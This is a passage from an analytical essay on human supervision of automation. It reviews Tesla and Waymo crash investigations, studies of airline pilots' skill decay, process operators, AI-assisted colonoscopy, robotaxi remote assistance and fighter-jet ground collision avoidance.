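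*Safety Drivers for Robocars* calls safety driving "a bit harder" than instructing a learner driver, because it goes on for so long and because paying attention gets harder as the car improves. Driving lessons are shorter, and learners make mistakes often enough to keep an instructor alert.

Like the person beside a learner, a car's supervisor needs to be able to predict another driver's mistakes and step in before they become urgent. But the comparison doesn't establish that supervisors need to be better *drivers*. In many places the person beside a learner need only be an experienced licence holder, such as a parent. Professional instructors also have to teach, which a car's supervisor doesn't.

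Bazilinskyy and colleagues observed eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, supervising what they believed was an automated car in traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back behind a screen showing the road ahead, while a hidden human drove. They kept checking the traffic around them and took control 43 times without any request from the system, often to avoid a conflict or keep the traffic flowing.

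The researchers conclude that safe use of such a system, nominally at SAE Level 3, requires active monitoring. Their evidence for this is weak, because they told the assessors that monitoring was their main task and made them responsible for motorway exits. But the study does illustrate how experts supervise with a short time budget. They step in early and accept that the automation will do less of the driving.

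### Tesla's supervised systems

The largest body of evidence on ordinary drivers comes from investigations of the carmaker Tesla. Its two main driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are both SAE Level 2.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). For 109 frontal collisions, the investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

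| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The obstacle in the worked example is visible for four seconds before a car that doesn't brake would hit it, so it belongs in the third row, where a second's hesitation can decide the outcome. In more than half of the crashes the driver had more time than that, and ordinary reactions should usually have been enough. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with braking data, the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA concluded that they weren't sufficiently engaged in driving, although they had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention.

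Like other accident files, these figures leave out the rescues, so they can't show how often supervision fails.

NHTSA also found 55 crashes in its detailed analysis in which the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough did this but left the speed control on. The car then drifted out of its lane, and in 43 cases it crashed less than five seconds after the override. Other makers' systems in the comparison let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed steering by themselves.

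Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen its checks on drivers. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

The newer investigations of FSD address more directly whether drivers have enough time. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an inquiry into 58 reports of cars running red lights, entering oncoming lanes and breaking other traffic rules. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had apparently stopped at a red light and then set off before it changed. Others had moved into an oncoming lane with little notice. A driver whose car is stopped at a red light has no reason to expect it to pull away, so the time budget begins only when the car moves. NHTSA's letter to Tesla that December, *Information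 Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), said the agency would assess whether FSD adequately indicates what it is about to do.

A second investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, which can blind FSD's cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras' visibility was poor, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long the system takes to alert the driver after detecting poor visibility, and how long after the alert it disengages. Those intervals determine much of the time a supervisor has to respond, and the supervisor's skill can't lengthen them.

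The supervisor's own input seems to have been the immediate problem in a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 went straight on where a residential street ended and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that Tesla's self-driving software, FSD, was on, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged FSD, but reports that the car's data indicated the driver then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The preliminary findings don't explain why the driver pressed the pedal, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published them.

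In such cases, the driver may mistake one pedal for another. Jackson tells of a driver who had set the cruise control and put both feet flat on the floor. The driver saw a red light late, pressed the clutch instead of the brake and ran into a stationary car. Nothing published so far establishes that such a mix-up happened in Katy, but supervision adds this risk because a manual driver's right foot is seldom far from the pedals.

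### Crash counts are not crash rates

The Associated Press reports that by July 2026, NHTSA had opened 46 special investigations in about a decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and that people had died in more than a dozen of those crashes. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more deadly crashes in November, based on partly redacted federal records.

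We can't tell from these numbers whether supervising a Tesla is more or less dangerous than driving one, because we don't know how far people drove with the systems on. If one system has 10 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 100 crashes in a billion miles, the second has ten times as many crashes but a tenth of the crash rate. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Even with those figures, a fair comparison would have to allow for the kind of road, the weather and the age of the car.

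The crash counts are uncertain. Tesla receives automatic reports mainly of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and only if the car still has a working antenna and a phone signal. NHTSA says airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record.

Tesla publishes crash rates, but they are hard to compare with other figures. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators complain that the company compares its crashes that set off airbags with a broader national category that includes milder crashes, and its fairly new cars with the much older average car. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule covers the 30 seconds before.

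That difference matters especially for takeovers. If the system creates a dangerous situation and the driver switches it off but still crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's method excludes the crash and NHTSA's rule includes it. NHTSA's longer window also includes crashes that drivers caused after switching off a system that was working properly. Neither window can separate the system's errors from the driver's.

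### When the supervisor has minutes

Pilots in cruise flight and operators of slow plants often have far longer. The crew of Qantas 32 spent about 50 minutes on procedures before they prepared to land, and the operators at Forsmark restored power after 22 minutes. With this much time, a one-second delay in taking over makes no difference, and supervisors can rebuild their knowledge of the system's state, consult colleagues and test an explanation before acting on it.

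Some nuclear regulators have made this a design principle. Under the 30-minute rule used in Sweden and Germany, designers must automate any safety action the plant needs within the first half hour of an accident. Operators can still act earlier, as they did at Forsmark, but the plant's safety isn't supposed to depend on it. Cars that stop safely by themselves apply the same idea on a much shorter timescale.

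Pilots in cruise sometimes have to act within seconds. If an airliner loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, its pilots may have only 30 to 60 seconds of useful consciousness. Airlines therefore make the first step very simple by having pilots put on their oxygen masks before they try to work out anything else. Collision-avoidance systems also give a simple instruction, to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. Their designers assume that the pilot starts to respond within about five seconds. In both cases someone has done the diagnosis in advance, so the pilot needs a well-practised response and very little state knowledge.

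A supervisor who has plenty of time can also lose it, as the crew of Air France 447 did when the pilot pulled the aircraft into a climb. Holding roughly the previous pitch and thrust would have left them minutes to diagnose the problem. Drivers seldom have this option, because a car that holds its speed and direction is usually still heading for the obstacle.

Time also does not help supervisors who are sure of the wrong explanation, as the pipeline operators in the Marshall case were for more than 17 hours. In a slow process, the supervisor's difficulty is mostly diagnosis, and the skill that matters is noticing when the evidence no longer fits the explanation. Drivers rarely have time to form a second explanation, but those who are ready to brake can do so without one.

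## What happens to skill that is not practised

Automation takes away some of the practice that keeps supervisors skilled, so according to premise 4 they will have less skill when they take over. Airline pilots are a good test, because they learned to fly by hand and now seldom do it. Pilots with little recent practice fly less accurately, although most stay within acceptable limits. Their ability to keep track of the flight and work out what has gone wrong seems to decline more, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one small study.

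### Two kinds of forgetting

*Skill decay* is the loss of an acquired skill through lack of practice. In the classic 1971 study of skill decay in flying, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups to fly on instruments in a simulator, one for twice as long as the other. They tested both groups again after four months without practice. Both had forgotten a good deal of procedure (which steps to take and in what order). Their control of the aircraft had worsened in a few respects, but never by enough to matter in operation.

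Research on other tasks has mostly found the same pattern. People forget little of a skill that involves continuous control, such as steering, but more of one that consists of separate steps. This is probably because continuous control gives constant feedback. A pilot who drifts 50 feet too low sees the altimeter needle move and climbs back, and makes dozens of such corrections in a few minutes. Someone who leaves out a step in a procedure may get no signal until the step matters.

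Hand-eye skill fades if people learn it poorly or go long enough without practising it. A review by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students practised keeping a marker on target for either one hour or eight. The longer they went without practice, the worse they did, and after two years the eight-hour group was no better than the one-hour group. Airline pilots have thousands of hours of practice, so they presumably forget more slowly.

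*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) points out that US rules reflect the difference between the two kinds of skill. A pilot carrying no passengers can still fly by looking outside after almost two years without flying. The limit for flying on instruments, which takes more thinking, is six months.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

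Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does most of the flying and they are supposed to monitor it. Casner and colleagues investigated whether monitoring is enough to preserve their skills.

Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours each, took part as paid volunteers. All said they had practised flying by hand a good deal in their early training, without an autopilot or a flight director (the display that shows which way to steer). Eleven still flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two also switched off the flight director.

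Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the aircraft climbs away instead of landing. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle showing the approach path reached the end of its scale.

| Assigned target | On autopilot | By hand, with flight director and automatic throttle | By hand, with neither |
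|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on arrival | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude on arrival | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Vertical path on approach | Not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Speed on approach | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Speed on missed approach | Not tested | 6% | 38% |

On the arrival and the approach, neither the level of automation nor recent practice made a significant difference to the number of errors. The missed approach was harder. Without the flight director and automatic throttle, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two conditions, but its table gives the figures as above.)

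The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer and its map. None of them still practised this. All but one could tune a beacon and all but one could fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how the equipment worked. But four failed to start a descent that they had just read from the chart and said aloud. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where the missed approach begins, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no such errors.

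The pilots found it difficult to know where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

In the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. The pilot's own altimeter lagged, and later the pilot's own heading indicator gave a false reading, while other instruments in the cockpit still worked. The third fault was a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong.

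| Pilots, out of 16, who | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly everyone noticed each fault, but many still followed the faulty instrument. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, which resembled the one that began the Air France 447 accident, 15 pilots followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. After the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the others had between four and thirteen warnings.

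These results are less clear evidence of decay than they seem. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. Some may never have been good at diagnosing instrument failures, and a false airspeed reading might also fool a pilot who flies by hand every day. The test was also harder than ordinary flying in some ways, because most of the pilots had never flown to the airport and the copilot carried out instructions but gave no advice. But pilots who doubt their skills may be less likely to volunteer, so the average airline pilot could be worse than those tested.

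In general, the pilots in the study kept their hand-eye skills and lost their thinking skills, but this pattern depends partly on where the researchers set the limits for an error. In the missed approach, pilots flying without aids missed 12 of 32 speeds, and the same proportion of pilots (6 of 16) flew the wrong heading.

### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, or about something else. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time. This fell to 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 7% without it.

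Pilots whose thoughts wandered more did not clearly make more errors in hand-flying, but they did make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). These figures are rough because there were only 16 pilots. The true correlation for navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate without it. But some pilots may be more distractible than others, in which case they would make more errors in the simulator without having lost any skill. Researchers would have to track the same pilots for several years to distinguish these explanations.

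If the first explanation is right, supervisors could practise much of the thinking without touching the controls. For example, when the computer works out where to begin a descent, airlines already expect the crew to check it with their own rough calculation. But it is hard to get people to keep doing this when the computer is almost always right.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009; work later reported in a journal article, Ebbatson et al., 2010) compared pilots with more and less recent practice. It tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each pilot flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then had to climb away because cloud hid the runway.

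All the pilots had just passed their regular licence check, yet examiners rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weak at handling the aircraft. A pilot's total flying hours had no significant relation to any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily on the approach. This difference in recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their speed control.

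They also tended to move the controls less, like the experienced process operators Bainbridge described. Ebbatson compared recent practice with 74 measures of performance and found 12 significant relationships, when chance alone would produce about four. So the overall pattern is probably real, though some of the individual results may be due to chance.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because pilots can often choose whether to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may do so more often. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly avoided this problem by comparing short-haul with long-haul pilots, because schedules largely determine how often each group lands. They tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random, rather than relying on volunteers. The pilots flew an approach by hand without a flight director, and the long-haul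 pilots were less accurate.

Age doesn't seem to explain the result, although long-haul pilots are older on average. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), which analyses the same flights, reports that the short-haul captains averaged 43 years old and had made about 17 landings in the past month, while the long-haul first officers averaged 36 and had made only two or three. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

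However, the long-haul pilots flew an Airbus A340 and the short-haul pilots flew an A320, which weighs less than a quarter as much. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the researchers acknowledge that aircraft type could explain part of the difference.

*Flying the Needles* is good evidence that pilots fly less accurately when they get little practice at landing. Its subtitle attributes the loss of skill to automation, but the comparison does not establish this. Both fleets are highly automated, and long-haul pilots land less often mainly because their flights are longer. Automation does make the shortage of practice worse, since without an autopilot long-haul pilots would at least fly by hand between landings.

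In a 1995 simulator study by Veillette, pilots used to automated aircraft strayed significantly further from the ideal path than pilots who were not, according to *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014). *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006) similarly found that, among 110 pilots, those more inclined to use automated modes had weaker manual skills, though this may be partly because weaker pilots rely on automation more.

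In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, however, Puentes found no significant difference between traditional and advanced cockpits in pilots' voluntary reports of badly controlled approaches flown by hand. Such reports are an imprecise measure because they depend on what pilots notice and choose to report.

### Why the pilot studies seem to disagree

Casner and colleagues describe hand-flying skills as largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hörmann describe them as eroding. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Casner's team counted errors beyond a set limit, and Haslbeck and Hörmann measured the average distance from the ideal path. Suppose a pilot used to stay within 4 knots of the right speed and now strays by up to 8. The pilot is twice as inaccurate but still makes no errors by a 10-knot standard.

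The study by Haslbeck and colleagues, which may include some of the same pilots as *Flying the Needles*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. It measured how far they deviated from the ideal path and whether they stayed within the licensing limits. The captains' typical deviation was more than twice as large as the first officers', but 20 of the 27 captains stayed within the limits throughout, as did 28 of the 30 first officers. Most of the captains therefore had enough skill for this approach, though with less margin than the first officers, and about a quarter would have failed a licence test.

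The findings on speed agree better. Casner's pilots got speed wrong more often than anything else on the missed approach, and speed had the strongest link with recent practice in Ebbatson's study. This makes sense, because the automatic throttle often controls speed even when the pilot steers by hand. Crews also let the speed fall too far in the crashes at Columbus in 1994 and San Francisco in 2013.

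Neither Ebbatson nor Haslbeck and Hörmann tested whether pilots could navigate without the computer or recognise a failed instrument, so their results can't confirm that thinking skills decay faster than hand-eye skills in working airline pilots. That conclusion depends on Casner's 16 pilots and on older studies of people who stopped practising altogether.

Pilots seem to know that they are out of practice, but they may underestimate how badly. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought that flying automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported that airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots in Gillen's research also rated their skills higher than their performance in the simulator justified.

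None of these studies establishes how fast pilots' skills decay. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) offers the formula R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), where R is the skill left after time t without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. It cites Casner's study for a 30% loss of thinking skills in four months, and at that rate a pilot would drop below 80% of the original skill after about two and a half months. But Casner's study tested each pilot only once and measured no such loss. The four-month interval comes from the 1971 study, so a training schedule based on this calculation would look far more precise than the evidence justifies.

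### Operators who came back after eight months

There is much less research on process operators. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) used a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life support system, which is similar to a small process plant. Automatic controllers kept the oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits. Participants watched for faults, diagnosed them, and took manual control when necessary.

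The researchers trained 25 people and brought 17 of them back after eight months without practice. One group had learned set procedures for dealing with faults, and the other had learned how the system worked.

| | First test | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a reading outside its safe range | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| The same, during faults they had practised | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Time to diagnose a fault, procedure group | 92 seconds | 131 seconds |
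| Time to diagnose a fault, system group | 109 seconds | 113 seconds |

The participants controlled the system better overall after the break, mostly because they did much better at the hardest faults, in which a control panel also failed. The researchers had asked them about such faults after the first test, which may have got them thinking about solutions. Control got worse only for the faults they had practised, though the readings were still out of range less than 1% of the time.

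The group that understood the system retained its diagnostic skill well. The people who had memorised procedures were still about as accurate as before but took 43% longer, which could matter in a plant where a fault develops quickly. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed other losses. Still, it suggests that "thinking skills" is too broad a category, since people may forget a list of steps sooner than how a system works.

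### Doctors who worked with AI

Some of the most recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. The doctor still moves the camera and searches, so the AI is more like a warning system than an autopilot. It raises the same question about what happens when the help is absent.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

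That is a large drop for three months, and it remained after adjustment for other factors. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could have caused part of the drop. Even if the AI caused it, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the computer to mark an adenoma and searched less actively when it was off, rather than forgotten how to recognise one.

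A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with AI, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
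| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. It may also matter that the AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results. If they largely ignored it, they had little reason to lose skill.

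The drop in the Polish study was 6 percentage points. The Norwegian result's margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely among experienced doctors, but a smaller one is possible. The two studies together don't establish whether AI makes doctors worse at working without it.

### Forgetting, never learning, and losing the teachers

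People use the word "deskilling" for three processes. A proficient operator can forget the skill. A newcomer who has always had the automation may never become proficient. And the people who could teach the skill may retire before they pass it on.

Forgetting is the process with the best evidence. The 1971 experiment measured it directly by testing the same people before and after a break, and the comparisons of airline pilots fit it fairly well. Forgetting is also the easiest process to reverse, which is part of the case for refresher training. MITRE describes an experiment in which people with more original training needed proportionately less practice to regain their former level.

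There is much less evidence about newcomers, because most studies test people who learned the skill before they relied on automation. The "less experienced" Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Some of Ebbatson's pilots had spent nearly their whole airline careers on automated aircraft, and they followed the approach path about as accurately as pilots with more experience of older types. But they had learned to fly by hand at flight school, so the result is only mildly reassuring. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines cut back early training in hand flying.

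It is also hard to tell a pilot who has forgotten from one who never learned. A single simulator test can't show the difference, and the case of the Columbus captain suggests that a good record on automated flights can't either.

The loss of teachers is the least studied of the three. If automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, as Bainbridge feared, the damage might take thirty years to appear, and by then it would be hard to separate from other changes in the industry. A few days of refresher training wouldn't repair it, because the new supervisors would have no earlier skill to refresh. None of the studies of pilots, operators or doctors followed a workforce for nearly that long.

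## When a less skilled supervisor is enough

Losing a skill matters only if the supervisor will one day need it. Designers can sometimes arrange the work so that nobody has to take control in a hurry, or so that the person checks a finished result instead of a running process. One or more of the four premises then fails, and a supervisor with less skill than a manual operator may be enough. However, several of the arrangements below have required more of people than their designers expected.

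### Bainbridge's rules for shutting down

Bainbridge decides what the human should do by asking how fast a failure develops and how much it costs to stop.

| The failure | Her answer | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Allows a simple, cheap shutdown | Shut down automatically | Finding the fault and restarting |
| Can wait several minutes | A person can shut down by hand | Diagnosis, then control |
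| Is faster than that, but not instant | A person buys time with a heavily practised response, and automation does whatever the person has no time for | A drilled response, then diagnosis |
| Develops within a few seconds, without warning | Respond automatically, whatever the investment | The aftermath |
| Is that fast, and no reliable automatic response is possible | Don't build the process if the cost of failure is unacceptable | Nothing |

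Supervisors face the greatest demands in the third row. For those cases, Bainbridge calls for frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and for designers who understand the possible failures well enough to be sure the drills cover every kind. In the first row, premise 3 fails because nobody has to catch up with a moving process.

A strict reading of the last row counts against SAE Level 2 cars on fast roads, where a failure can leave the driver about two seconds to react. A carmaker could fairly reply that people also crash when they drive by hand, so what matters is the difference between the two crash rates. That argument depends on rates that nobody has yet measured well.

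### Reactors and driverless metros

Bainbridge gives the pressurised water reactor as an example of a system that can fail too fast for people to respond. A typical protection system compares readings from several independent sensors with fixed limits. If enough readings are outside their limits, it releases the control rods without operator approval, and they fall into the core within a few seconds.

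But a reactor that has shut down still produces heat from radioactive decay. This is about 6 or 7% of its full output at first and about half a percent a day later, or 15 megawatts for a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling, and all three cores melted. Automatic shutdown therefore spares the operators a decision they would have had seconds to make, but leaves them with a cooling problem that can last for days. Handling it doesn't require quick reactions, but it still requires skill in diagnosis.

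A driverless metro comes closer to having a truly safe way to stop. The track is in a tunnel or behind fences, and the signalling system keeps other trains at a distance, so a train with a fault can usually just brake. Staff in a control room then talk to the passengers and send someone to help. They need to know the network and its procedures, but not how to drive a train well.

There are exceptions. Operators generally try to get a burning train to the next station, because a tunnel is a bad place to stop it. Someone must also move a train whose automatic control has failed. In May 2021, after such a failure on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line, a staff member was driving an empty train by hand. The train went the wrong way and hit an automatic train head-on, injuring more than 200 people. Staff on a driverless line seldom drive, but that doesn't show that lack of practice caused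 the mistake.

### Remote staff who advise without driving

A driverless taxi has to stop by itself, and staff in an office may then help it continue. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. With one agent for every 43 cars, nobody is watching each car's road. An agent answers a question sent by a car, then goes back into a pool to wait for the next one.

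Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a similar system in a letter to the US senator Edward Markey. If no one answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the senator that its agents answer within seconds on average, that the car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits, and that it can reject the advice. The car resolves most of its questions before an agent replies.

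Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February they had used it only in training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla's staff therefore need some hand-eye skill and a fast connection, while Waymo's agents mostly need to interpret a scene correctly.

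In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports. The agent was needed only in the minutes after the collision, once the car had handled the first few seconds itself, so premise 3 hardly applied to the agent.

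Premise 2 still applied to an agent in another case, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

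Almost anyone standing in the street could have answered the question correctly, so it didn't call for exceptional skill. The car had already stopped, so there was no time pressure either. The preliminary findings don't explain the agent's mistake. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the error wasn't unique to remote work. But the mistake weakens the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore unsafe advice, because this car was behaving safely until the agent gave it the wrong answer.

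Outsiders can't tell in what share of requests agents make such mistakes, because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

### When stopping is the hazard

A stopped car is safe only if nobody needs the space it occupies. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

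According to the city's account in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and video showed fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes.

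Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. That keeps about eight agents busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, answering them takes 100 agents. A company with 70 will have a queue, however skilled they are. Remote assistance depends on cars needing help at different times, and a power cut, flood or earthquake can make them all need it at once. Hundreds of cars could then freeze in the middle of a disaster, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out.

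The job also changes when many cars stop together. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. An agent who answers one car's question at a time can't do that, because it requires an overview of the whole street.

Often the person who has to deal with a stalled robotaxi doesn't work for the company that runs it. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, reports that the city and Waymo agreed they had relied too much on emergency crews to remove disabled cars. A firefighter who has to move a robotaxi must handle a case the automation couldn't, in the middle of another emergency. Texas has tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews there too, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

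A driverless car's attempt to stop safely sometimes goes wrong. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is usually safer, but this car needed to stay where it was. In 2026 Waymo paused its service in Atlanta after one car stopped in flood water, the Miami Herald reports.

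Remote assistance also can't correct a mistake that the car hasn't detected. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026. Some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. One tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California barred the company's cars from freeways, and Waymo then stopped driving on interstates nationwide.

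The recall remedy is a software update, which makes sense because more skilled agents would have made little difference if the cars never sent them a request. Someone watching the road might have noticed the closed lane, but remote agents don't watch it. So the design relieves people of watching the road only to the extent that the car can detect situations it can't handle.

### Automation that corrects the pilot

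The roles can also be reversed, with a machine standing by to correct a person. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It uses a digital map of terrain height and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. The system intervenes only when this path is about to come within a set margin of the ground. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

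In 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. The aircraft dived at more than 600 knots while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the F-16 out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew it home.

This arrangement reverses premise 1. The human keeps the routine work, and the machine, which doesn't get bored waiting, handles the rare emergency. The pilot therefore stays in practice and doesn't have to sit watching for a failure. Intervening at the last moment also keeps false alarms rare, because a pilot who means to pull up will normally have done so already. Uber's test car in Tempe also delayed braking to avoid false alarms, but the delay continued past the point when braking could have stopped the car in time.

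The system needs an accurate map and position, and it can't protect against hitting the ground in the same way during a landing. A pilot can also override it. It only makes one kind of lapse less likely to be fatal. It doesn't make combat flying easier, so an air force wouldn't use it as a reason to choose weaker pilots.

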